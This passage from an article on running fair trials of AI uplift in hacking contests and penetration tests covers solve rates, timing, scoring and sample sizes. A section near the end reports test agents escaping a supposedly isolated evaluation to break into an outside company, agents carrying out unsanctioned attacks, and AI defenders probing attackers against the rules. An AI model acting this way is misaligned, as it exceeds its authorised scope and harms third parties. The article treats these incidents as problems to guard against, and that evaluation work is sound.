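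With two groups of equal size, such a test needs four times as many teams as the main comparison to reach the same precision, because the difference between the groups' uplifts has twice the margin of error of the overall uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the same multiple. If the difference in uplift is half as large as the average uplift, detecting it takes 16 times as many teams.

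Experts are usually the scarce group. In *Studying Personality and Attacker Behavior in a Deceptive Multi-Stage Capture-the-Flag Environment*, Alasiri and Hasan call recruiting skilled professionals "notoriously difficult", and their main study had 20 participants of varying expertise. But they also describe an earlier experiment on deceiving attackers, the Tularosa Study, which involved more than 130 professional red teamers (people paid to simulate attacks).

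Organisers of a contest with a hundred teams should use skill groups to balance the arms and publish each group's uplift with its interval, but they should not claim to know which group benefits most. If finding that out is their main aim, they should recruit clear beginners and clear experts in equal numbers and leave out the people in between, because any difference in uplift is likely to be largest between those two groups.

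## How should solve rates and solve times be calculated?

Even when an organiser has measured skill and assigned teams fairly, different calculations can give very different results from the same flag submissions. For NeuroGrid, Hack The Box's briefing reports the AI side's solve rate as both 1.7 and 3.2 times the human-only side's, and its other figures imply 2.7.

### Which teams to count

According to the briefing, 73.3% of the AI teams that attempted a challenge solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The counts printed beside the first percentage, 87 of 120, give 72.5%, not 73.3%. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rate was 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams. The ratio of these two rates, about 1.7, is the source of the briefing's claim of a "70% higher solve rate".

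Multiplying these figures gives a solve rate for all attempting teams. On the AI side, 72.5% × 27% is about 20%, or seven of the 36 challenges for an average team. On the human-only side, 46% × 16% is about 7%, or fewer than three challenges, which makes the ratio about 2.7. This is approximate because it uses rounded percentages and assumes that 27% and 16% are averages per team. Rounding could move the ratio to between 2.5 and 2.8, so it doesn't explain the 3.2.

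The same method gives a rate for all registered teams:

| Teams counted | AI side | Human-only side | Ratio | Question that the rate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All registered | 15% | 5% | 2.9 | How much does a team solve after signing up? |
| Attempted at least one challenge | 20% | 7% | 2.7 | How much does a team solve once it has started? |
| Solved at least one challenge | 27% | 16% | 1.7 | How much do teams solve if they solve anything at all? |

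Teams chose their own side in NeuroGrid, so none of these ratios measures the effect of AI. Even in a randomised trial, the average should include teams that solved nothing, because AI can change which teams solve at least one challenge. Suppose half the human-only teams solve ten challenges each and the other half solve none. AI lets every team solve two more, so half the AI teams solve 12 and half solve two. The average over all teams rises from five to seven. Among teams with at least one solve, the average falls from ten to seven, so AI appears to do harm even though it helped every team.

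The main solve rate in a randomised trial should therefore follow the intention-to-treat rule and include teams that never started.

People can also mislabel a rate when they repeat it. Hack The Box's press release describes the 16% as the rate for "top human-only teams", and Mitchell writes that both the 27% and the 16% are rates for top teams. In the briefing, both rates are for teams that solved at least one challenge, a group that includes 441 of the 958 human-only teams.

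A solve rate also needs a fixed unit of success. 0ca reports an 84.4% completion rate for NeuroGrid, based on 38 of 45 flags, but the contest had 36 challenges because some contained several flags. The choice of unit made more difference at Cyber Apocalypse, where CAI captured 30 of 77 flags (39%) but completed 20 of 62 challenges (32%). Counting flags gives credit for partial progress, but it also gives more weight to challenges whose authors happened to divide them into many steps. The organiser should choose one unit in the analysis plan and use it for both arms.

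Percentile ranks also depend on which teams are counted. Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven security competitions in 2025 and reports that it finished 297th of 10,460 teams at picoCTF. That put Claude in the top 3% of all teams, but in the top 5% of the 6,533 teams that solved at least one challenge.

### Averages of ratios

Hack The Box's 3.2, like its figures for difficulty tiers, is an average of the ratios for individual challenges. Averaging ratios gives a lot of influence to challenges that few people solve, as an example with two challenges shows:

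| Challenge | AI-augmented teams | Human-only teams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| B | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Average | 22.5% | 10.5% | 3.5 |

The average of the two ratios is 3.5. But if the organiser pools the challenges and divides one average solve rate by the other, the result is 22.5 / 10.5, or about 2.1.

The two methods weight the challenges differently. If *h* is a challenge's human-only solve rate and *r* is its ratio, the pooled figure is

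(sum of *h* × *r*) / (sum of *h*).

Challenge A therefore gets 20 times the weight of challenge B, and the pooled figure is (20 × 2 + 1 × 5) / 21. Averaging the ratios gives A and B equal weight, even though the ratio for B depends on very few solves. With 100 teams in each arm, six teams solved B, one of them human-only. If one more human-only team had solved it, the ratio for B would have halved to 2.5. The average ratio would have dropped from 3.5 to 2.25, while the pooled figure would hardly have changed.

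According to the briefing, its method keeps challenges with high participation from dominating the result. This aim is reasonable because a pooled ratio mostly reflects the easier challenges. But averaging the ratios lets rarely solved challenges dominate instead, as Mantra could have done in the Hard tier with a single AI solve.

The method also affects results for easier challenges. The published solve rates for the Very Easy tier are 42.6% and 19.1%, a ratio of 2.23, but the briefing gives the AI side's advantage there as 2.40.

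An average of ratios also depends on which group's rate is the denominator. Suppose AI-augmented teams solve one challenge at twice the human-only rate and another at half the human-only rate. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so AI-augmented teams appear to be 25% better. Inverting the ratios gives 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so human-only teams appear to be 25% better. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios would remove this contradiction, but rarely solved challenges would still have too much influence.

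A simpler method is to average each arm's solve rates across the challenges and subtract one average from the other. In the table, the gap is 12 percentage points. This method counts every challenge equally, and a small denominator can't inflate the result. An organiser who also wants a ratio can divide one average by the other and report both averages beside it.

### What "43% faster" refers to

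Hack The Box's briefing states that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved something, 186% faster in the top 10% and 312% faster in the top 5%. These percentages compare speeds, so "43% faster" means 1.43 times as fast and "312% faster" means 4.1 times as fast. A 43% increase in speed would shorten a one-hour solve to 42 minutes, but a reader who took it to mean 43% less time would expect 34 minutes. Publishing the solve times avoids this confusion.

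Help Net Security's March 2026 report on the same research contradicts the first figure, saying that AI-augmented teams were "marginally slower on average" across all solving teams. The briefing's method note specifies the median solve time among the teams that solved each challenge, whereas the news report gives neither a number nor a method. Hack The Box's press release, also from March, matches the briefing, giving a speedup of 1.4 times across all teams. It describes the lower-performing AI teams as 12.5% slower. None of the three documents explains the contradiction. Until Hack The Box releases the solve times, nobody should cite NeuroGrid as evidence that AI made the average team faster or slower.

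The press release also presents a speed ratio as a gain in output, with "up to 4.1x more output for elite teams". Mitchell similarly writes that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times more tasks. A ratio of solve times can't support either claim, because a team that works four times as fast doesn't solve four times as many challenges if it soon runs out of ones it can solve. The briefing's solve rates already measure output, and for the top 5% the AI side's rate was 1.69 times the human-only side's.

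### When the clock starts

A solve time can run from the start of the contest or from the moment a team opens the challenge, and the choice can change which side looks faster. For example, a person who solves four challenges one after another, each in an hour, finishes them one, two, three and four hours after the contest starts, for a median of 2.5 hours. Four agents that work in parallel, each spending two hours on a different challenge, have a median of two hours. The agents are faster when measured from the start of the contest, but the person took half as long on each challenge.

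Anthropic attributes some of Claude's speed in the AI vs Human contest to parallel work. Claude also started 32 minutes after the contest opened, because the researcher responsible for launching it was moving into a new apartment. It finished 30th of 161 teams, and Anthropic calculates that it would have come 22nd if it had solved the same challenges 32 minutes earlier.

Time measured from when a team opens a challenge excludes such delays, but some teams open every challenge at once to read them, and some leave one open overnight. Teams with AI may also choose to open different challenges. The contest clock is safer for the main analysis because it starts at the same moment for every team. Organisers can use the opening times, along with records of who was working, to study how much effort each solve took.

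The organiser must also say how the times were combined. Kearns and colleagues report that the median time to the first solve of a hard challenge at picoCTF 2026 was 5 minutes, while the mean was 29 minutes because a few challenges took much longer to solve than the rest.

### Solves that never happened

The speeds in both NeuroGrid and RAND's trial cover only those who finished. This survivor bias can make a team look slower because it solved more challenges. Suppose a team without AI solves two challenges in an hour each. With AI, it solves both in half an hour each and also solves a third in six hours. Its mean solve time rises from 1 hour to 2.3 hours.

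The median of that team's times falls to half an hour, which gives the right impression in this case, but a median can also mislead. Suppose ten teams in each arm work on one challenge for up to 12 hours. Three human-only teams solve it, after one, two and three hours. In the AI arm, three similar teams take half as long, and four slower teams, which would have failed without AI, solve it after eight, nine, ten and 11 hours. The median among solvers is two hours without AI and eight hours with it. Hack The Box correctly describes its medians as robust to outliers, but a median of recorded solves still leaves out the teams that failed.

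A time-to-solve curve avoids this by keeping every team in the denominator. At each moment, it shows the share of all teams in the arm that have solved the challenge so far:

| Hours since the start | Solved, human-only | Solved, AI-augmented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% |
| 12 | 30% | 70% |

The AI arm is ahead or level at every point. The curves also show that AI speeds up the quick teams early and, much later, lets slower teams succeed, which a single average could not show.

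If a team hasn't solved the challenge by the 12-hour deadline, the organiser knows only that its solve time is longer than 12 hours. Statisticians call such a time censored. The organiser should keep it in the analysis because it still carries information.

One way to summarise a curve is to average the time each team took to solve the challenge, counting 12 hours for every team that failed. In the example, this gives 9.0 hours for the human-only arm and 7.7 for the AI arm, so AI saved an average of 1.3 hours within the 12-hour limit. Another summary is the time by which half of the teams in an arm have solved the challenge. This is nine hours for the AI arm, but the human-only arm did not reach half within the limit.

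Some teams stop before the deadline. If a server fault ends a team's contest after five hours, the organiser can use the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to draw curves of solve rate over time when some observations end early. The method counts the team as not having solved the task for those five hours, then removes it from the denominator. It assumes that the reason the team stopped is unrelated to how it was doing. A team that gives up because it is stuck violates this assumption, so it should stay in the denominator, counted as not having solved the task, until the deadline.

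### Why the stopping time matters

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, entered CAI in a 48-hour contest run by Dragos, a company that specialises in the security of industrial control systems. More than 1,000 teams took part. People supervised the agent, fetched the challenges, submitted its flags and gave it occasional hints. The table compares its score with that of the team that eventually won:

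| Hours since the start | CAI | Eventual winner | CAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,900 | 7,300 | −4,400 |
| 7 | 11,700 | 8,700 | +3,000 |
| 8 | 13,300 | 11,700 | +1,600 |
| 10 | 15,100 | 15,900 | −800 |
| 24 | 18,900 | 18,900 | 0 |
| 48 | 18,900 | 19,900 | −1,000 |

CAI would have placed first if the contest had ended after eight hours, but it was sixth after 48 hours. The scores don't include deductions for the contest's official hints, which CAI took whenever they were available.

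The operators had planned to run CAI for only 24 hours, so its score at 48 hours understates what it could have achieved in a full run. But the pause probably had little effect on its score. CAI made its last solve after about 20 hours, with two challenges left. No team solved the first, and CAI had already failed at the second despite human help. The fairest comparison is at 24 hours, because both sides had been free to play for the same time. At that point, CAI was level with the best human team.

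Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues emphasise that CAI reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams. They calculated this by converting each team's time into points per hour and averaging those speeds. Averaging the times instead gives 9.28 hours for the human teams, compared with 5.42 for CAI, which would make CAI 71% faster. CAI was only 3% faster than the fastest human team, or about ten minutes ahead. One of the paper's tables gives the human average as 6.43 hours, which doesn't match the five individual times.

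The choice of milestone can also change which side looks faster. CAI took 3.45 hours to reach 5,000 points, while the same five teams averaged 2.42 hours. An organiser who picks the milestone after seeing the scores can therefore favour either side.

The authors work for Alias Robotics, the company that develops CAI, so they have a commercial interest in the figures they highlight, but they publish enough of the scoreboard for readers to check those figures. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, reports peak and final ranks for five contests. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI ranked 22nd when its operators stopped it after three hours, and it finished 859th because it did not run for the remaining days. The 22nd place may overstate its performance relative to people, who have no reason to rush during the first three hours of a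 contest lasting several days.

The same paper projects that CAI would have reached the maximum score in another contest, Pointer Overflow, if it had kept running. CAI solved 44 challenges in its first 8.5 hours but only 14 in the remaining 15.5 of its 24 hours. Its pace fell from about five solves an hour to about one. The unsolved challenges were probably the hardest for it, so a projection from its average pace is too optimistic.

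Anthropic reports that Claude's results followed a similar pattern in a contest run by Airbnb. Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th of about 180 teams.

The organiser should choose the main stopping time before the contest, based on the study's purpose. A few hours may suit a study of attackers who must finish before being detected, while a study of each side's best possible performance needs several days. Publishing the full curves lets readers see the results at other stopping times.

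### A model for repeated solves

A contest with 40 teams and 36 challenges produces 1,440 results, each a solve or a failure. Results from the same team are not independent, because they depend on the same people, tools and free hours. A team that solves one hard challenge is more likely to solve the next, and a team whose agent crashes may fail at several. In the extreme case, where every team solves either everything or nothing, 36 challenges provide no more evidence about the effect of AI than one would. An analysis that treats all 1,440 results as independent will produce margins of error that are too small. The organiser also has to allow for this dependence when deciding how many teams to recruit.

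A simple safeguard is to calculate each team's solve rate and then compare the average of those rates between the arms, so that each team contributes one number. This should be the main analysis in most contests, but it can't show where AI helps.

For that, the organiser can extend the Rasch model, which places teams and challenges on one scale:

log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = θᵢ − *b*ⱼ + β*A*ᵢ + γₜ*A*ᵢ

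The symbols mean the following:

- *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that team *i* solves challenge *j* before the deadline, so the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a solve.
- θᵢ is the ability of team *i* without AI. The model assumes that abilities follow a bell curve across teams.
- *b*ⱼ is the difficulty of challenge *j* for teams without AI.
- *A*ᵢ is 1 if the lottery gave team *i* access to AI and 0 if it did not.
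- β is the effect of AI access on challenges in the easiest tier.
- γₜ is the extra effect of AI in tier *t*, the tier that challenge *j* belongs to. It is zero for the easiest tier, and a negative value means that AI helps less than it does there.

Suppose β is 1.0 and γ for the hard tier is −0.4. Without AI, a team of average ability (θ = 0) has log-odds of −1 of solving a hard challenge with *b* = 1, or a 27% chance. With AI, the log-odds are −1 + 1.0 − 0.4 = −0.4, or a 40% chance. On an easy challenge with *b* = −1, AI raises the chance from 73% to 88%.

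The ability term accounts for the dependence between a team's solves, since each team has the same θ across all its challenges. It also lets teams that solved nothing stay in the analysis, as evidence of low ability or of challenges that were too hard. If the organiser has scores from a qualifying test, adding them to the model makes its estimates more precise.

Random assignment is still essential. Each team is in only one arm, so the model can't separate a team's ability from the effect of AI. It can estimate β only if ability is similar in the two arms on average.

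The model also assumes that AI helps equally with every challenge in a tier. The graphical program at William & Mary shows how wrong this can be. If the claim is meant to cover challenges outside the contest, the organiser should also let the effect of AI vary between challenges. This will widen the margins of error, because ten hard challenges are only a small sample of all possible hard challenges.

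Most readers can't interpret log-odds, so the organiser should use the fitted model to predict every team's solve rate in each tier, once with AI and once without, and publish the averages. This gives a gap in percentage points for each tier. If the predicted overall gap is far from the simple difference between the arms' solve rates, the organiser should look for an error in the model before publishing either.

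### Cost, wrong submissions and human hours

Solve rates and solve times don't account for cost. The security firm OtterSec argues in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that a Jeopardy leaderboard increasingly measures how much a team can spend on AI. Organisers should therefore report the cost per solve, which is a team's total spending, including on failed attempts, divided by its number of solves.

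Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues criticise model developers for leaving out such figures, pointing out that Anthropic allowed Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 30 attempts at some challenges without disclosing the cost in its report. The criticism is fair, but their own headline comparison also leaves out the cost per solve. They report that their system cuts the price of processing a billion tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) from $5,940 to $119. A cheap model can still cost more per solve if it needs many more tokens or fails more often.

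The contest platform records wrong submissions, so they are easy to count. In 2026, Kearns and colleagues saw bursts of incorrect flags at picoCTF, faster than anyone could have typed them. A team that submits 50 wrong flags before the right one has shown less skill than a team that submits only one wrong flag, even if both get the same points. The organiser should report wrong submissions per solve for each arm and apply the same limit on guesses to both. Repeats of the same wrong flag should be counted separately, as they may only mean that a script was stuck.

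Human hours should include the time people spend launching agents, moving files and submitting flags. In the AI vs Human contest, Anthropic's researcher went back to moving boxes after starting Claude, so those solves took almost no human time during the contest. At picoCTF, Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher was copying challenges into a chat window by hand. Finishing times alone would not show how much human work each result took. If a contest offers hints, the organiser should also count how many each team took and publish scores with and without the hint deductions.

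## Do results on contest challenges hold for penetration tests?

Contest results only partly carry over to penetration tests. Unlike a contest player, a penetration tester has to decide where to look, judge whether a weakness is real and how much it matters, and explain it to someone who can fix it. AI might help a lot with the work that contests measure and very little with the rest, or the reverse.

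### What a flag leaves out

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had professionals and autonomous agents test a live university network. They also tested how much it helps to know that a weakness exists. They asked their own agent, ARTEMIS, to find four weaknesses that people had found, with hints of varying detail and a two-hour limit. It found three with the most detailed hints and one when told only which machine to examine. They made a single attempt at each level of detail, so the numbers are rough, but ARTEMIS found every weakness with at least one kind of hint. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them. The title and category of a contest challenge give similar hints, and contestants already know that there is a weakness to find.

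Contest players don't have to judge severity either, because the organiser sets the points. In the university test, one professional reported that anyone could read a directory of 27,000 users and classed the finding as informational, but the graders rated it critical. Another reported an open remote-control service as critical, but the graders rated it low.

Most contests also don't measure whether anyone would have noticed the attack. In May 2026, AISI described its cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attacks) as small and undefended, with the attacker already inside. In July, AISI added that the ranges lacked defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. An attacker that a real company would catch within minutes can therefore still complete the attack chain.

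Capturing a flag does not show which other systems a team touched on the way, or whether the team could write a report that an administrator could act on.

### Why flags are still useful

Scoring by flags is objective and cheap because it requires no human judges. Flags also make a test repeatable, as RAND's rerun of its attack chains showed. Nobody can repeat the university test on the same network, because the university's staff fixed all the reported weaknesses before publication.

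On a range with planted weaknesses, the organiser can also calculate what share of them a team found, which isn't possible on a real network because the total is unknown. The ten professionals found 49 different weaknesses between them, with no one finding more than 13, and they may all have missed many more.

An organiser can combine the two approaches by hiding flags in a realistic range and also requiring a report. Another option is to test on a copy of a real system. AISI describes an AI-assisted test on a staging copy of its own environment, with detection systems and defences that exactly matched the live ones.

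### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on a university network

Lin and colleagues used a network of about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. They recruited the professionals through referrals and security communities, paid each $2,000, and asked each to work at least ten hours during four days of access. Everyone used the same kind of virtual machine.

ARTEMIS is a harness that directs several sub-agents at once and checks their findings before submitting them. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mix of models. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted. The researchers also tried six other combinations of harness and model. Two refused the task, and one stalled without finding anything.

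Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 8 for critical to 1 for informational, and for technical complexity. If *D* is the difficulty of detecting a weakness and *E* the difficulty of exploiting it, the complexity points were

*D* + *E* if the tester exploited it, or *D* − 0.2*E* if the tester only confirmed it.

| Rank of 15 | Entrant | Submitted | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
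|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
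| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. But the study compares people with agents and doesn't measure uplift, because no professional worked with ARTEMIS. Its human arm may not have been strictly human-only, since the printed instructions for participants contain no rule about using AI.

In the study, contest results did not predict a large difference between two AI agents on a real network. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the challenges in Cybench, the benchmark built from past contests, and the simpler harness CyAgent solved 45.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute that gap to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 scored 53.2 and CyAgent with GPT-5 scored 19.4. Each had only one run there, so the size of the difference is uncertain, and there is no similar evidence about people using AI.

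Other features of the study make the comparison between people and agents less certain. The best professional had done considerable reconnaissance before receiving the virtual machine. The researchers designed a second version of their harness after studying one professional's work on this network. It's unclear whether the scored runs used that version, but if they did, the agent benefited from a competitor's experience. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so avoiding detection didn't count. The researchers acknowledge that ten professionals were too few for adequately powered significance tests.

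The paper's abstract compares $18 an hour for an agent with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version of the agent came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither agent cost includes the person who watched each agent throughout.

### How the scoring rules affect the ranking

The formula does not deduct points for false findings. The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS submitted two, and a penalty of more than 2.6 points for each would have put it behind the third-placed professional. Its lead may have been smaller, because the results table gives the fourth-placed professional 64 severity points while the published list of findings implies 72. With 72, that person would have come third, 1.4 points behind ARTEMIS.

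The GPT-5 version received 14 points for finding a default password on one server and another 14 for finding it on a second. If the graders had merged these into one finding, its total would have dropped from 53.2 to 39.2, and it would have beaten three professionals instead of five. Counting both is defensible because the client has to fix two machines and no professional got into the older one. But a study should set its rule for merging findings before anyone sees them.

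The formula also favours testers who exploit what they find. If detection difficulty is 2 and exploitation difficulty is 8, a tester earns 10 complexity points for exploiting the weakness but only 0.4 for confirming it. The fourth-placed professional had as many valid findings as the winner but apparently exploited few of them. This scoring suits the researchers' aim of studying attack skill, but a client with a live system may be better served by a tester who confirms a dangerous weakness and stops.

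### When the scenario decides who gets an agent

Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, held with Hack The Box from 1 November to 14 December 2025, came closer to measuring uplift. Gray Swan, an AI security company, offered $100,000 in cash and prizes for attacks on web applications, open-source software and networks of several machines. Participants had to demonstrate an actual compromise instead of submitting an artificial flag. Depending on the scenario, they either worked alone or guided an AI agent. However, according to the event page, they could also deploy agents "at any point", so it is unclear how separate the two conditions were.

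If each scenario is tested under only one condition, researchers can't separate the agent's effect from the scenario's difficulty. Suppose people complete scenario A 60% of the time alone and 70% with an agent, and scenario B 30% alone and 40% with an agent. If everyone has the agent for A and works alone on B, the gap between working with the agent and working alone is 40 points, although the agent adds only 10.

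Rotating the scenarios fixes this. Half the participants, chosen at random, attack A with the agent and B alone, and the other half do the reverse. The average is then 55% with the agent and 45% without it, which gives the correct gap of 10 points. The organiser should also vary the order, since people improve with practice and may copy the agent's approach when they later work alone. Balancing the order doesn't fully remove the effect of this copying, so the scenarios should also need different techniques.

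Participants had to complete a pre-event survey to qualify for prizes, partly so that Gray Swan could measure uplift. Earlier scenarios stayed open as new ones appeared each week, so analysts would also need to record when people attempted each one. Gray Swan promised to publish combined findings, but its *Latest News* page listed none in October 2026.

### What skilled participants cost in sample size

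Rotation is especially valuable when participants are scarce. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded a series of experiments on how mental biases affect attackers. The experiments did not test AI, but they show how much work a realistic trial with skilled people requires. IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR3* (2025) reports that 20 red-team participants in the third experiment each spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network, a total of 320 hours spread over nearly eight weeks. At the $200 an hour that Lin and colleagues effectively paid, those hours would cost $64,000, not counting the range or the staff.

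*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) reports that the other two experiments had 19 and 20 participants. Each participant attacked their own isolated copy of the same network of about 40 machines, so no one could affect anyone else's results. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* also lists a study in the same programme that relied on questionnaires and timing data from 111 experts.

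The scores from the university test suggest that a trial with 20 people can detect only large effects. The professionals averaged 61 points, but their scores ranged from 25 to 111, with a standard deviation of about 28. With ten such people in each arm, the difference between the arms would have a margin of error of about 27 points either way. AI would have to raise the average score by more than 40% before the trial could reliably distinguish its effect from chance.

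The organiser could instead have each of the 20 people work one day with AI and one day without, on rotated networks, and compare each person's two scores. If scores on the two days had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error would fall to about 13 points, the same as with 80 people divided between two arms. However, the tasks would have to be shorter, which may leave too little time for a realistic intrusion.

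All the IARPA-funded experiments except the second, which served as the control, included planted clues meant to trigger biases. The experiments took place months apart and used different scenarios and measurements, so a difference in their results could have several causes. This is another reason to run both arms of an AI trial at the same time.

### A scoring scheme for findings

The organiser can keep the severity weights that Lin and colleagues used and add rules for the problems in their scoring. The deductions here are suggestions:

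| Part of the assessment | Rule |
|---|---|
| Severity | 8, 5, 3, 2 or 1 points, by written criteria |
| Evidence | The same severity points for a confirmed weakness as for an exploited one, with exploitation reported separately |
| Duplicates | One award per team for each underlying fault, with all affected machines listed |
| False findings | Deduct 2 points each |
| Scope breaches | Deduct 10 points, give no credit for anything gained by the breach, and publish the number |
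| Report | Ask an administrator to reproduce and repair each fault from the report alone, and publish the success rate |

A 2-point deduction for a wrong report discourages careless reports without deterring useful ones. A team gains on average by reporting a possible critical weakness if it has more than a 20% chance of being right, but it needs more than a 50% chance for a low-severity one. The deduction for a scope breach is larger than the reward for any single finding, but a team with many findings could still score high after a breach, so the results have to list the number of breaches separately.

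Two graders who have no stake in the result should assess every finding independently, with a third to settle disagreements. In the university test, the team that built ARTEMIS also designed the scoring formula. Graders could recognize an agent's report even with the names removed, because several of the agents' titles in that study were in all capitals or began with "Critical". An editor who takes no part in the grading should therefore put every report into a common template with neutral titles, without changing the technical content. The administrator who tests whether the report is usable still needs the original text.

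When several teams report the same weakness, the graders should rate it once and use that rating for every team. This also saves work, since the professionals' 69 valid submissions covered 49 weaknesses. The organiser should fix the weights and deductions before the test, then publish each part of the score so that readers can try other weights. If only severity had counted, for instance, the professional who placed fourth would have come first.

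### Defenders who respond

RAND recommends tests with active defenders because agents now do so well against passive targets. Sperisen and colleagues add that AI may also help defenders, which attack-only tests don't measure. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI is building harder evaluations with active defences.

Defenders make a test more realistic and its results more variable. Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests with defenders cost much more to build and depend on the defenders' skill. If the AI-augmented teams happen to face the weaker defenders, AI will look better than it is. Each defending team should therefore face AI-augmented and human-only teams equally often, on separate copies of the network, without being told which attackers have AI. Results against the same defending team are also not independent, so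 the organiser needs many defending teams as well as many attackers.

qweary (2026), in *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, describes what can happen without these precautions. At this live student contest in March 2026, volunteers attacked the networks of eight student teams and one team of AI agents. Four of the student attackers used qweary's AI tool and four did not. qweary found the difference in output "immense", but nobody had assigned the tool at random, and qweary also passed access to teammates and helped finish their attacks. The organisers told the attackers to stop submitting routine findings after the first day, which put a ceiling on the count.

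The AI defenders' behaviour changed during the contest, so a later attacker would have faced a different opponent from an earlier one. After the attackers sent them a message hinting at hidden compromises, the defenders started shutting down their own services. They also probed the attackers' systems, which broke the rules.

AI defenders can at least start every run from the same state. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a design in which an AI attacker faces the same network with and without AI defenders, who use increasingly sophisticated strategies. For a trial with human attackers, a simpler option is a fixed response, such as cutting off an account a set time after an alert. This is less realistic than a skilled defender, but it is the same for both arms. To learn whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, the organiser has to vary access to AI on both sides.

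### Keeping the test within its limits

An organiser can't assume that an agent will stay inside a test just because it was instructed to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported the break-in in August. AISI also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in an exercise that ran seven models 122 times on two ranges, and on 1 October it described changes to the security of its evaluations.

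Four safeguards should be in place before any team starts:

- **Isolation.** A range should have no route to outside systems beyond what the test strictly needs, and someone independent should check this before the start. A live network can't be isolated in the same way, so it needs closer supervision.
- **Written scope.** The owner should authorise a list of permitted systems and actions. Everything else is off limits, including suppliers and other third parties.
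- **Live monitoring.** A person with the power to intervene should watch every agent for the whole run. In the university test, a researcher watched the agents while a member of the IT staff watched the network.
- **A stop rule.** The organiser should write down what will trigger a stop and who can order one, and should rehearse it. Lin and colleagues could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection.

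Lin and colleagues observed no breach of scope by people or agents. In addition to giving instructions, Beltz and colleagues used firewall rules and monitoring software to log any contact with forbidden parts of the network. Both arms need the same scope and the same threshold for being stopped. Otherwise, closer supervision of the agents could make them look more dangerous or less productive than the people.

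Staying in scope is also worth measuring. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A client would want to know this about an agent even if the agent found more weaknesses than any person.

### How safety stops count in the analysis

A team that the organiser stops for its own conduct should still count in its assigned arm's results, because removing it would make that arm look better. The team keeps the points it earned legitimately, takes the deduction, and gets no more time. Suppose eight of ten AI-augmented teams score 60 points, the organiser stops the other two at 20, and the human-only teams average 50. The AI arm averages 52 with the stopped teams and 60 without them, so removing them would raise the apparent benefit of AI from 2 points to 10.

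If a team was stopped because of a false alarm or a fault in the range, it should get its lost time back. If it can't resume, the organiser should treat its result as incomplete, as with a server fault in a contest. Someone who doesn't know the team's arm or score should determine the cause from the logs. The organiser should publish the number and causes of stops in each arm, and repeat the analysis with the stopped teams scored at zero to see whether the conclusion changes.

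## What would a sound comparison look like from start to finish?

Suppose an organiser can recruit 180 teams of three and wants to know how much a supervised agent adds to their performance in a contest. Before anyone writes a challenge, the organiser puts the aim of the trial into three sentences:

- Question: Does access to an agent that people supervise raise the share of new hacking challenges that a team of three solves in two days?
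- Primary outcome: A team's score is the number of challenges it solves before they close, divided by 24.
- Main contrast: The effect is the average score of the teams assigned to supervise an agent, minus the average score of the teams assigned to work without AI.

A lottery sends 60 teams to each of three arms:

| Arm | What the team may do |
|---|---|
| Human-only | Use ordinary security tools, but no generative AI |
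| Supervised agent | Direct, correct and restart the agent, and solve challenges by hand |
| Restarts only | Choose a challenge for the agent, start it, and restart it with the same instructions |

The third arm helps separate the agent's contribution from its supervisors'. The organiser could run this arm without contestants and divide all 180 teams between the other two, which would make the main contrast more precise. But the third arm would then leave out people's judgement about when to restart and which challenge to try next.

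### How many teams the trial needs

The organiser assigns whole teams because the members work together, so one member's AI would help the other two. Statisticians call this design a cluster randomised trial. *Consort 2010 statement* (Campbell, Piaggio and colleagues, 2012) gives this kind of spillover as a reason to assign groups instead of individuals.

In each arm, 60 teams attempting 24 challenges produce 1,440 results. Because results from the same team are related, they carry far less information than 1,440 independent ones would. The size of the loss depends on the design effect,

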